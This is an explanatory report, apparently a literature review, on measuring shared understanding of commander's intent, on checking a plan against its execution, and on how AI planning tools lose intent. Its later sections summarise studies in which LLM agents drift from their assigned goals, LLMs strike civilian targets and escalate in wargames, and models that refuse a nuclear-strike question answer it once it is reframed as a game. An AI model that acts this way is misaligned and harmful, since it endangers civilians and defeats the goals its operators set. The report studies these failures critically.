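Researchers can also ask about several courses of action at once. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, compared how a commander and subordinates ranked the same courses of action, and used the correlation between the rankings to measure how far they shared an interpretation. The usual formula for such a correlation is Spearman's:

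ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of options, d is the difference between the two ranks an option receives, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The score ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. With five options, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so the formula becomes ρ = 1 − Σd² ÷ 20.

Suppose the enemy has blown up the road bridge and one company is already on the far bank. A floating bridge would not be ready until noon, and the tanks need seven hours from there to the garrison, so they would arrive at 19:00, an hour too late. The battalion commander and three invented captains rank five options for the company:

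| Option | Battalion commander | Adams | Baker | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the ford for the tanks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard the site of a floating bridge | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Recross the river by boat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Advance on the town alone | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Attack defenders inside the hospital | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Sum of squared differences** | | **2** | **2** | **20** |
| **Spearman's ρ** | | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.0** |

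Adams and Baker both score 0.9, and random rankings would do that well only once in 24 tries. But Adams would guard the floating bridge, and the tanks would arrive too late. Baker would hold the ford, as the commander wants, and makes only one mistake, near the bottom of the list, where it will probably never matter. Cole would also hold the ford but scores zero. That low score is a useful warning, because if the enemy closed the ford, Cole's next choice would be to attack the hospital.

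Spearman's formula gives every swap of neighbouring ranks the same weight, wherever it occurs in the list. It also doesn't account for the line between acceptable and unacceptable options, which in this case falls just below the first. A researcher could fix this by asking the commander to mark that line and then checking whether each subordinate's first choice is above it. Ranking also doesn't test whether the captains would have thought of the ford themselves, since the researcher puts it on the list.

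In Murphy's Australian study, brigade commanders and their subordinates also read one-sentence scenarios and ranked four possible reactions to each. According to Stewart's review in Stouffer and Farley, some teams agreed well with their commander, but in one scenario three subordinates largely agreed with one another and not with the commander. If Murphy had measured only how well the subordinates agreed with one another, they would have seemed to understand their orders. The sample was too small for a formal analysis.

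Winner and colleagues also used their measure to compare intent statements that listed the values subordinates should use to prioritise actions with statements that listed the specific actions the commander preferred. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced closer agreement. This fits the bridge example, where "prefer the road bridge to the ford" is useless once the bridge is gone, but "arriving by 18:00 matters more than which crossing we use" still helps. The participants were doing a simulated law enforcement task, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a battalion staff.

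### True-or-false tests

During Multinational Experiment 3, staff in several countries planned an operation over a secure network. Andrew Leggatt, a British researcher, used true-or-false statements to test whether they understood the exercise commander's intent. The commander, a US Marine major general, helped write the statements. Over four days, more than 100 participants marked 24 of them true or false and rated their confidence in each answer.

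According to Stewart's review, participants were 70 percent accurate, but guessing would get about half of the answers right. If people either knew an answer or guessed, a score of 70 percent would mean that they knew 40 percent of the answers. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best because they were better at rejecting false statements, though no better at recognising true ones. For someone checking a plan, spotting what the commander would not want is the more useful skill. Participants in non-English-speaking countries scored lower than the rest but were just as confident.

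Farrell (2004) studied the same exercise in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*. Participants also rated how consistent other teams' actions were with the commander's intent, and Farrell placed the headquarters' common intent between medium and low. The staff never produced the final order, which shows that scoring 70 percent on a quiz does not guarantee a plan. Farrell describes confusion over the planning method, too little training and a mid-exercise reorganisation, so poor understanding of intent was at most part of the problem.

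*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) used similar questions in a peace-enforcement exercise with American and Singaporean staff. One group had email, text chat, a shared drive and face-to-face meetings. The second group also had video calls, internet telephony and shared maps and documents. The second group did worse, although the researchers had expected it to do better.

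They scored each person using d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often someone accepts true statements with how often they accept false ones. Pure guessing gives a score of zero. The group with basic tools averaged 1.35 and the better-equipped group 0.49. For a person who leans towards neither answer, those scores correspond to about 75 and 60 percent correct. The two groups were about equally confident, so the better-equipped group apparently didn't know that it understood less.

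This doesn't prove that the extra tools caused the harm. Only 21 people in the first group and 23 in the second answered all the questions, and the groups had different commanders. Two thirds of the first group had experience of peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with less than a fifth of those in the second group who answered that question. The first group's commander also put one officer in charge of making sure everyone understood the intent. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

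### A very small literature

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) later tested whether agreement can improve, in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, with 166 US soldiers in 49 teams. After the teams had discussed scenarios for 45 to 75 minutes, subordinates' answers were closer to their leaders', and the improvement was statistically significant. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the questions a second time. Some teams were also random groups with a randomly chosen leader, and people who have just met can easily learn a lot about each other. The paper does not report how often subordinates read the intent correctly.

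The literature is very small. Stewart's 2008 review covered eight pieces of work. One was the untested proposal by Hone and colleagues, one described a training tool, and two analysed the same multinational exercise. Stewart also noted that no validated measure of common intent existed, so any claim about how much is enough was arbitrary. Of the studies described here, only Shattuck's asked commanders in real units to judge what their own subordinates would do when the plan failed.

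A 34 percent match, a rank correlation of 0.9 and a score of 70 percent on a true-or-false quiz measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. If a software company announced that its planning tool agreed with commanders 70 percent of the time, nobody could say whether that was better than a captain until some captains had taken the same test.

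## How do subordinate commanders compare a plan with its execution?

Subordinate commanders compare what the plan forecast for a given time or event with what their units report, then judge whether the difference threatens the commander's purpose. US doctrine calls that difference a variance. A battalion can run late and still achieve what the brigade commander wanted, or finish on time without achieving it, so subordinate commanders can't tell from the variance alone whether a unit has departed from the intent.

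The 2019 edition of ADP 5-0, the US Army's general manual on running operations, makes comparing the plan with its execution a continuous duty of the staff. The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) provides a quick procedure for acting on what the staff finds, and its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) explains an earlier version of that procedure step by step. The ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), shared by the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, covers measurement.

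### What the staff watches

The US Army's staff guide describes a plan as "a reasonable forecast of execution" and a starting point. The Army's 2026 paper on division planning adds that a good plan helps units act effectively when something unforeseen happens, whether or not events follow the plan.

Much of the forecast is in the execution matrix, a table of each unit's tasks and their planned times. At the bridge, the matrix might show the upstream company across the river at 04:30, the battalion holding both ends of the bridge at 06:00, and the tanks starting to cross at 09:00. Units report as they complete each task, and the staff marks it off.

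The staff also keeps a common operational picture, a shared display that usually includes a map. The staff guide's sample checklist for the display has ten items, including unit locations, supply routes and known enemy positions, but not the commander's intent. Someone watching the display can see that a company is late, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether the delay matters.

The checklist does include the commander's critical information requirements, which are the facts the commander needs for the most important decisions. The US Army's *The Operations Process* (2012), an earlier edition of ADP 5-0, divides them into friendly force information requirements, which concern the commander's own side, and priority intelligence requirements, which mostly concern the enemy. At the river, the brigade commander would need to know how much weight the bridge can carry and whether the enemy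 has occupied the ford.

Commanders use both answers at a decision point, a time or event at which they expect to have to choose. The brigade commander wants a report on the span by 07:00 to choose between the bridge and the ford. Suppose the tanks need ten and a half hours from the commander's order to reach the garrison by way of the ford. If the order goes out at 07:00, they arrive at 17:30. After 07:30, the ford is no longer an option, because the tanks would miss the 18:00 deadline.

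*Planning to Win the Tactical Level Fights* (2022), an article on the military leadership website From the Green Notebook, describes two ways to record such choices. A decision support matrix lists the decision points from the wargame and what the unit should do at each. A decision support template shows those points in time and space.

In one example, the ALSSA Center manual lists seven conditions for going ahead with an amphibious landing. One is that there has been no "significant destruction of key bridges" that would hinder troops leaving the beachhead. According to the manual, the staff still has to define each condition exactly. The brigade has the same problem, since a "usable" bridge could be usable by infantry, trucks or tanks.

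Each staff section also keeps a running estimate, a continuous assessment of the situation. The estimate should show whether the operation is "proceeding according to the commander's intent" and whether the force can support what it plans to do next. This definition comes from the 2019 edition of ADP 5-0, as quoted in a lessons-learned paper distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Under official doctrine, then, staffs compare events with the intent as well as with the timetable.

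In practice, according to the same paper, staffs often give commanders raw data without analysis. For example, a staff might report "Bridge taken at 06:00, one support cracked" without the engineers' estimate that the tanks can't cross and that the brigade has until 07:30 to choose the ford. The US Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO*, which draws on observations from several large exercises, also found that staffs often failed to get commanders the information they needed for decisions.

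### A late company and a cracked bridge

Suppose the upstream company takes 40 minutes longer than planned to carry its boats to the river. The attack starts late, and the battalion doesn't hold the bridge until 06:40. The engineers still need their full three hours, so the tanks reach the garrison at 16:40 instead of 16:00. This is well before the deadline, so the delay is a variance but not a departure from intent.

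The delay still affects the decision about the ford. Suppose the engineers' first look at the span takes half an hour. They should have finished at 06:30 but will now finish at 07:10, ten minutes after the brigade commander wanted an answer. The commander can wait, because the ford remains an option until 07:30, but needs to know that the report will be late.

Suppose the battalion takes the bridge at exactly 06:00, but one of the enemy's explosive charges goes off and cracks a support. The bridge can now carry light vehicles but not tanks. Every task in the execution matrix has been on time so far, but the tanks can't reach the garrison by this route. The crack is a variance under the ALSSA Center manual's broad definition because the plan forecast an intact bridge, but a staff that tracks only times won't notice it.

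The manual distinguishes measures of performance, which show how well a unit carried out an action, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether conditions are changing as the commander wants. Measuring effectiveness requires several observations over time. Completing a task doesn't prove that it had the intended effect, because it may have been the wrong task, the unit may have done it badly, or the enemy may have countered it, as happened with the cracked support.

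For the bridge, the measures might look like this:

| Measure | Kind | Plan | Late company | Cracked bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time the battalion holds both ends | Performance | 06:00 | 06:40 | 06:00 |
| Time the engineers finish their first look | Performance | 06:30 | 07:10 | 06:30 |
| Weight the span can carry | Effectiveness | 70 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Tanks' expected arrival by this bridge | Effectiveness | 16:00 | 16:40 | None |
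| Damage to the hospital | Effectiveness | None | None | None |

The performance measures flag the harmless delay and miss the failure. The weight limit and the tanks' expected arrival reveal it.

Somebody has to collect those measures early enough for the commander to act on them. If the engineers report only when they finish their work at 09:00, and the brigade commander then sends the tanks to the ford, the tanks reach the garrison at 19:30, an hour and a half too late. According to the ALSSA Center manual, staffs should choose indicators that they can collect with a reasonable use of resources and that change quickly enough to be useful. The weight limit meets that standard only if an engineer is close behind the infantry. The engineers also need an estimate of how much weight the span could carry before the attack, to compare with what they find.

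The line between performance and effectiveness is less clear than the table suggests. Staff can use a performance measure to check whether a unit completed its task to standard. If the standard in the execution matrix is "holds a bridge that can carry 70 tonnes", they will catch the crack with a performance measure. According to the manual, performance measures are typically simple to choose and effectiveness measures are typically challenging. The bridge is easier to assess than some of the manual's examples, such as a change in the enemy's "momentum" around a city.

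Different people may also monitor the two kinds of measure. In the Navy's system, according to the manual, the intelligence centre usually collects measures of effectiveness while the current operations staff tracks performance. If the brigade had a similar arrangement, the officer who marks the bridge as captured might not be the one who hears about the crack.

### Carrying out the plan or changing it

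An execution decision carries out something the plan anticipated or can accommodate, while an adjustment decision changes the plan substantially. Sending the tanks to the ford is an execution decision for the brigade commander, who prepared that choice in advance. If the enemy has also mined the ford, looking for another crossing and redirecting the whole brigade to it is an adjustment decision. According to the US Army's staff guide, commanders may let their deputies, chiefs of staff or operations officers make execution decisions, but normally keep adjustment decisions for themselves.

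The Army's method for both is the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. While the full seven-step planning process looks for the best solution, the rapid process looks for one that is timely and effective within the commander's intent. The guide accepts that much of it may happen in people's heads. It has five steps:

1. Compare the current situation to the order. The staff looks for signs of a variance. The guide's examples include success or failure in crossing a gap, damage to civilian infrastructure that affects movement, and harm to civilians from artillery or air strikes.
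2. Determine the type of decision required. The staff asks whether the variance threatens the main part of the operation, or offers a way to succeed faster or with fewer resources. It also asks whether the unit can deal with the variance within the existing plan.
3. Develop a course of action. A new option may change how the unit carries out the operation, but it must conform to the commander's intent.
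4. Refine and validate the course of action. The staff checks that it is feasible, suitable and acceptable, usually by wargaming it mentally.
5. Implement. The headquarters normally issues a fragmentary order, which changes only part of the existing order. If there is time, leaders use a confirmation brief or backbrief to check that subordinates have understood.

The staff can do the first two steps in either order or at the same time.

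The third step is only as reliable as the written intent. If the brigade writes only "opening a crossing" in its statement, a staff officer could reasonably propose the floating bridge, which would be ready too late to relieve the garrison.

Staffs also look for particular information and can overlook everything else. The guide uses "exceptional information" for facts that nobody asked for but that could affect a decision, and notes that they usually reveal a need for an adjustment decision. The upstream company's report of an unguarded railway bridge would qualify. The brigade commander asked only about the road bridge and the ford, so an inattentive staff might overlook the report.

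Variances can also be opportunities. If the defenders flee and the battalion holds the bridge at 05:00, the engineers can finish at 08:00, but the brigade gains an hour only if someone tells the tank crews to be ready. One of the two surprises in Shattuck's experiment was an opportunity.

Fixed meeting schedules can slow all of this down. The guide's sample headquarters schedule includes a commander's update at 08:00, which is half an hour too late for the ford. US Army observers have criticised units for sticking too rigidly to their meeting schedules. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1* opens with an imaginary division that loses half its bridging equipment in the middle of a river crossing, a problem that can hardly wait for the next meeting.

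### When should a subordinate act, report or ask?

Under the US Army's staff guide, subordinates should have "maximum latitude" to meet the higher commander's intent when the original order no longer applies. This is compatible with commanders keeping adjustment decisions for themselves, because each commander has a plan at his or her own level. The battalion commander can change the battalion's plan as long as the result serves the brigade commander's intent, but only the brigade commander, or someone with delegated authority, can redirect the brigade's tanks.

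Doctrine has no simple formula for when a subordinate commander should act, report or ask. A reasonable rule is to act when the change affects only the commander's own unit, and to report anything that changes a time or condition other units depend on. Asking makes sense when the commander must choose between different parts of the intent.

If a company is running late, the battalion commander can accept the delay without asking permission but should report the new times, because the tank crews, traffic police and supply truck drivers are all still following the old ones.

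In the cracked bridge example, the battalion commander should report the damage immediately, without waiting for the engineers to calculate an exact weight limit. The ALSSA Center manual states, "Bad news does not get better over time." The commander can also start moving the company on the far bank towards the ford, if the rest of the battalion can hold the bridge without it. The brigade will probably need soldiers at the ford, and the company can turn back if the brigade commander chooses another option.

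Suppose, though, that the engineers offer to strengthen the span in four hours. The tanks could cross at 10:30 and arrive at 17:30, the same time as if they used the ford. But the engineers would have to store materials in the hospital's car park, which might draw enemy fire. The battalion commander may not know whether the brigade commander would prefer that risk to the risks of the ford, so he or she should ask.

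If the radio fails, the battalion commander can't ask. The ford would be the safer choice, because it gets the tanks to the garrison on time without putting the hospital at more risk. The battalion could send a messenger to the tanks.

### When software wrote the plan

To interpret a difference between the plan and its execution, the staff needs to know what the forecast was based on. Suppose the plan gave the upstream company 60 minutes to carry its boats four kilometres to the river, and the company took 100. It may have spent the extra 40 minutes hiding from an enemy patrol, in which case the delay is little evidence that the rest of the timetable is wrong.

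But the planner may have assumed a speed of four kilometres an hour, which is reasonable on a road, when the company had to cross muddy fields at 2.4. Every other march across similar ground will then take longer than planned. If the company later has to walk six kilometres to the ford, it will take 150 minutes instead of the planned 90. If the tanks have to wait the extra hour for the company to secure the far bank, they will reach the garrison at 18:30 instead of 17:30.

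Someone can ask a staff officer where the 60-minute forecast came from, but if an automated planning tool made it, the order may contain only the number. The staff then can't tell whether to ignore a 40-minute variance or recalculate every march in the plan. A language model can give a reason when asked, but the reason may be plausible and still have had nothing to do with the original forecast.

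Decision points have the same weakness. The brigade's staff can accept a report at 07:10 because it knows that the ford remains an option until 07:30. If the plan included only "decide by 07:00", the staff couldn't tell whether a ten-minute delay mattered. It might send the tanks to the ford unnecessarily, or assume it had time to wait when it didn't.

Human planning has some of these problems too. Planners may not pass on every assumption with the order, and their forecasts can be too optimistic. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) warns that staffs usually play the enemy in a wargame in a way that supports their chosen plan, and avoid situations in which it would fail. Software could test the plan against many more enemy reactions. But officers who took part in a wargame have some idea of which reactions they didn't try, while officers who receive a finished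 plan may have none.

The simplest remedy is to write the assumptions beside the forecast. The ALSSA Center manual recommends that staffs record the assumptions and reasoning behind their judgments of progress and review them periodically. It also suggests asking questions that could prove a favoured explanation wrong. In the river example, an extra column in the execution matrix could list "four kilometres an hour, on roads" beside the company's march. If the company ran late, an officer could read the entry, ask about the mud and correct the time for the march to the ford.

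Software might list a plan's assumptions more thoroughly than a tired officer would, but the list's reliability depends on how the tool works. If the tool calculates march times with a formula, it can print the speed it used. If a language model wrote "04:30", it may not have calculated the time, and an assumption added afterwards would give the staff false confidence.

### Can software track the plan?

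Software can already do part of the comparison. If vehicles transmit their positions, a program can compare each unit's expected arrival time with the planned one and show which units are running late. This saves work, but a program that compares only arrival times would miss a problem such as a cracked bridge.

AI researchers have a more promising approach called execution monitoring. The program stores the conditions that each step of the plan requires and checks them as events unfold. For example, the step "tanks cross the bridge" requires a bridge that can carry 70 tonnes. The program could then raise an alarm at 06:30, as soon as the engineers reported a limit of 15 tonnes, instead of at 09:00, when the tanks missed their crossing. It could also store the purpose as a condition, such as "tanks reach the garrison by 18:00", and recalculate after every report whether the tanks can still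 arrive on time.

This works only if someone enters the right conditions. A program that stores "bridge secure" and receives the report "bridge secure" will not flag a problem. Some parts of the intent are also hard to turn into conditions. A program can check whether artillery has fired within 500 metres of the hospital, but it would need a much longer list of conditions to recognise every other way of endangering the patients.

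Little public evidence exists on how well such software works in a real headquarters, and no published trial seems to have tested whether it helps staffs notice a departure from intent sooner. In the peace-enforcement exercise, the better-equipped group understood the intent less well, which is a reason for caution, although the equipment may not have been the cause. A tracking display might also draw the staff's attention to whatever updates automatically. Vehicle positions can update automatically, but a cracked support appears only after an engineer inspects the bridge and reports it.

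## How does a tool receive intent, and where does it get lost?

An automated planning tool can receive a commander's intent as a list of goals and constraints, as a score to maximise, or as instructions in ordinary language. Parts of the intent can be lost before anyone types it in, when the software converts it into its own terms, or hours later, after the tool has worked through a long series of tasks or the situation has changed. Researchers have studied most of these losses in games, office tasks and simulated crises, so the error rates could be quite different for a brigade staff.

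### Goals and constraints

If someone writes the intent as goals and constraints, software can search for a plan mathematically. A goal is something to achieve as fully as possible, and a constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. For the bridge, the goal might be to get the tanks to the garrison as early as possible, with four constraints:

- The tanks arrive by 18:00.
- The span can carry 70 tonnes.
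- No artillery lands within 500 metres of the hospital.
- No more than one company crosses by boat at a time.

The software discards any plan that breaks a constraint, however fast the plan is. An officer can read the list of constraints, object to one or notice that one is missing. But commanders write in prose, so somebody has to convert it into constraints.

In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2023), Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues tried to automate the conversion. They used the board game Risk, in which players fight for territory on a map. They recruited 230 people online and showed them maps on which two opponents had already placed their troops. Each player placed 14 troops, rated six goals from −100 to 100 and chose up to eight constraints. A rating of 100 for "maximize battles" meant the player wanted to fight as often as possible,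 and a typical constraint was "I must have troops on Red". The players then wrote their own descriptions of their strategies, which averaged about 100 words.

This produced 1,053 examples, which the researchers used to train a small language model to infer the goals and constraints from a player's description and troop placements. They did not build a planner that used the results.

### A score to maximise

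A score combines several measures into one number, so software can rank any two plans. In reinforcement learning, a program plays through a simulation many times and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) reports that one such program needed 112,000 practice battles to learn a simulated river crossing.

The crossing took place in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. The friendly force had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The score added ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted ten for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

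### Instructions in ordinary language

A large language model can work from ordinary prose without a formal list. COA-GPT, built by Goecks and Waytowich at the US Army's research laboratory, does this with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Their prompt told the model to act as a military commander's assistant and included a few lines of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and types of attack and defence. The model had to order every friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. Staff then added the mission, a description of a river and its four bridges, and a list of the units on both sides. Within seconds, the model produced a plan with a name, a short description and a map. The commander could then correct the plan in writing.

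The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without corrections, the plans based on text alone scored higher on average than the reinforcement-learning programs' plans. After corrections, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's mean score.

Goecks and Waytowich conclude that the corrected plans followed the commander's intent. But the corrections were two fixed messages containing orders. One told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the other assigned a bridge to the scouts and split the remaining ground forces into two groups. The model carried out these orders, which shows that it could follow detailed instructions. A better test of intent would have given the model the reason for a change and let it work out what to do.

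COA-GPT is already dated, since much stronger models have replaced the one it used. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a newer South Korean design that uses a language model for one step. The model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, the purpose, and the assigned and implied tasks. Other programs would combine this with maps, weather and reports on the enemy, generate many courses of action, and wargame each against the enemy's most likely plan. The commander would see the courses of action ranked, with reasons, and make the final decision. The paper describes no experiment, so it shows how engineers expect a tool to receive intent but not how well the method works.

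### Intent that nobody stated

The simplest way to lose intent is to leave it out of the prompt. COA-GPT's prompt had places for the mission, the terrain and the forces, but none for the commander's intent. The model had to explain why each plan was "suitable", which the prompt defined as able to accomplish the mission objective. The Army's test of suitability also requires a plan to fit the commander's intent. In the bridge example, a model given COA-GPT's prompt would be told that the battalion had to take the bridge by 06:00, but not that the tanks had to relieve a garrison by 18:00.

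Most of the intent statements Klein studied gave no higher-level goal, so a better prompt would not help much if the staff copied in a typical one.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured what happens when a prompt omits a requirement. They had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and investors pressed the agents to favour companies with low emissions instead. One version of the prompt stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including money tied up in stocks it already held, and the other left this out. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal in full with the explicit prompt but struggled to do so with the vaguer one. Most of the other models did about as well with either, or slightly better with the explicit prompt.

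In an earlier study of the same simulation, *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect. All four of the older models they tested drifted from their assigned goal to some degree. The models drifted significantly less when the prompt described profit as their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore emissions completely. A brigade commander can't borrow this wording, because "Your one and only goal is the bridge" would make the deadline very clear but would also instruct the tool to ignore the hospital.

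Database agents can misread an ambiguous instruction and carry the mistake through later planning and execution, according to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). In a military plan, a misreading of "secure the bridge" could likewise affect the artillery plan, the engineers' timetable and the supply routes before anyone notices.

### Meaning lost in translation

Even when the commander has stated the intent, software may convert it badly. Tambwekar and colleagues tested their interface on 30 strategies that it had not seen during training. They gave the same strategies to 114 people recruited online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The average results were:

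| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model did best but still got more than half of the goals wrong. It only had to place each goal in one of five ranges, so random guessing would have got about 1.2 out of 6 right. The constraint scores may also overstate everyone's accuracy, because the researchers counted a slot correctly left empty as a correct answer.

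Some of the errors may not have been real misunderstandings. One player's 60 for "maximize battles" may mean the same as another's 100, and nobody could recover that difference from the text. Real intent statements could be harder to convert, because the players wrote their descriptions just after filling in the list of goals and constraints and probably reused its vocabulary. The people in the comparison were online volunteers with a short tutorial, so the study does not show that software reads intent better than a trained staff officer.

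A fixed list of categories can also lose part of the intent, though this point rests on reasoning alone. If the software has a category for "hold the bridge" but none for "keep the bridge strong enough for tanks", it can't record the second requirement even if it parses the sentence correctly.

The South Korean design shows how part of the purpose can be lost during extraction. In a sample analysis by Park and colleagues, the purpose is to let follow-on forces manoeuvre, but the end state is only that the enemy is neutralised within the area. At the bridge, a battalion could meet that end state by killing every defender, even if tanks could no longer use the span.

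Large language models avoid the fixed list, but they can be sensitive to wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a prompt about a simulated crisis, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Two staff officers who word the same intent differently might therefore get different plans, and neither would know unless they compared them.

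### A score that stands in for the purpose

Suppose a tool ranks plans for taking the bridge with this formula, in which each measure runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

Score = 0.5 × speed + 0.3 × enemy losses + 0.2 × own safety

Plan A is a heavy artillery barrage on the bridge, followed by an attack. Plan B is to send one company upstream by boat and attack both ends of the bridge.

| Plan | Speed | Enemy losses | Own safety | Score | Can tanks cross afterwards? |
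|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | No |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.66 | Yes |

Plan A scores 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.83, and plan B scores 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.66. The tool recommends plan A, although the shelling leaves a span that can't support tanks. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula doesn't measure what the brigade commander needs.

Changing the weights is a poor remedy. Plan B would win only if own safety had more than two thirds of the total weight, and the reason would be unrelated to the bridge. A version of plan A that kept the infantry further back and scored 0.9 for own safety would beat plan B whatever the weights.

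The staff could add the condition of the span as a fourth measure, with 1 for a usable bridge and 0 for a ruined one. But if it counted for only 10 percent of the score, plan A would still win by 0.75 to 0.69. A constraint is more reliable. If the staff requires a span that can carry 70 tonnes, the tool discards plan A whatever its score. The tool must also predict the damage, since a simulation with indestructible bridges would let plan A through.

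The staff still has to think of every constraint that matters. Suppose plan C leaves the bridge intact and obeys the ban on artillery near the hospital, but fires anti-tank missiles past the hospital. It scores 0.8 for speed, 0.7 for enemy losses and 0.8 for own safety, so its overall score is 0.77 and it beats plan B. The staff would have to add another constraint to rule it out.

The scoring in the COA-GPT experiment had similar gaps. The mission was to seize an objective, but the scoring rules that Goecks and Waytowich describe give no points for seizing it. They give 10 points for each friendly unit that crosses and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtract 10 for each friendly unit lost. Two results that few commanders would consider equal can therefore get the same score. If all 16 friendly units crossed and destroyed all 17 enemy units but lost ten of their own, they would score 160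 + 170 − 100 = 230. If they crossed, destroyed ten enemy units and lost three, they would also score 160 + 100 − 30 = 230.

This problem also appeared in the results. COA-GPT's total score came close to the human expert's, but its plans lost more friendly units than those of the expert or the reinforcement-learning programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle. This is plausible, but a commander who saw only the total score would not have known about the extra losses.

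*MA-Bench* (2026), a newer test of operational planning by language models, points out that the COA-GPT study judged plans by simulated battle results rather than by whether they followed doctrine. MA-Bench's score weights mistakes by severity and includes vetoes, so a serious enough mistake can presumably disqualify an otherwise good plan. A veto on a ruined bridge would work like the 70-tonne constraint.

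Park and colleagues extract the intent at the start, but their example criteria for comparing plans are the probability of success, expected damage and reliability. If "success" means taking the bridge, plan A could still rank first. The system would need to include the purpose in its definition of success.

### When the model fills the gaps

No commander can state everything in an order, so a language model has to fill the gaps with assumptions from its training. A battalion commander fills them too, but draws on military training and experience with the brigade commander who gave the order. The model's assumptions may be reasonable, but the brigade commander didn't choose them and may not know what they are.

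*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared the choices of three models in 90 simulated crises. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The possible targets included a bridge on a supply route and a civilian hospital.

LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, but only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. All three models faced the same crises with the same options, so a headquarters that changes its model may also change how often its tool selects civilian targets.

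These strikes made up a small share of the models' choices, though even one recommendation to bomb a hospital is unacceptable. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's average is about 1.4 percent of the maximum.

The harm also grew as the crises went on. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate the civilian casualties from each kind of strike. For strikes on civilian targets, or on sites with both civilian and military uses, the average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The conflicts may have become more violent, so the increase doesn't show that the models had lost earlier information.

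There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to a planning tool. Half the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression. The models played national leaders rather than staff officers, and newer models have replaced all three. No human players faced the same crises, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

Drinkall adapted a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models in the 2024 study were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

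Payne ran a more recent simulation of nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models scaled back their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. A planning tool with the same tendency might never include recrossing the river by boat among its options for a company cut off on the far bank. This is speculative, because a company on a riverbank is very different from a state in a nuclear crisis. But the staff would struggle to spot this kind of bias, because they would see only the options the tool produced.

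### Missing facts about resources and conditions

A tool can interpret the intent correctly and still produce a bad plan because it lacks information about the unit's resources. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which compares Western doctrine on mission command, notes that descriptions of intent often include resources, assumptions, constraints and limitations. Park and colleagues warn that inaccurate mission analysis makes flawed courses of action much more likely, and they want it to be the most precise step in the system. Neither paper tests what happens when a particular fact is missing, so this argument rests on reasoning.

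If nobody tells the tool that the battalion has boats for only one company, it might plan for two companies to cross upstream by 04:30 and attack the far end together. But the second company would have to wait for the boats to come back. If that took an hour, the company would cross at 05:30 and have only half an hour to reach the bridge and help capture it. The plan serves the commander's purpose but is not viable.

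A missing fact can also cause a departure from intent. If the tool's input includes the requirement to leave the bridge usable but not the weight of the battalion's tanks, the tool might treat a span that can carry only trucks as usable. The resulting plan could complete every task on paper and still leave the tanks unable to cross.

A supply officer would probably catch the error with the boats. The risk is higher when the tool gets its facts automatically from a database, because the staff may assume the database is complete. COA-GPT received only an identification number, type, side and position for each unit. That was enough for the game, but a real battalion commander would also need to know about boats, fuel, ammunition and how long the soldiers had been awake.

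### Instructions that fade

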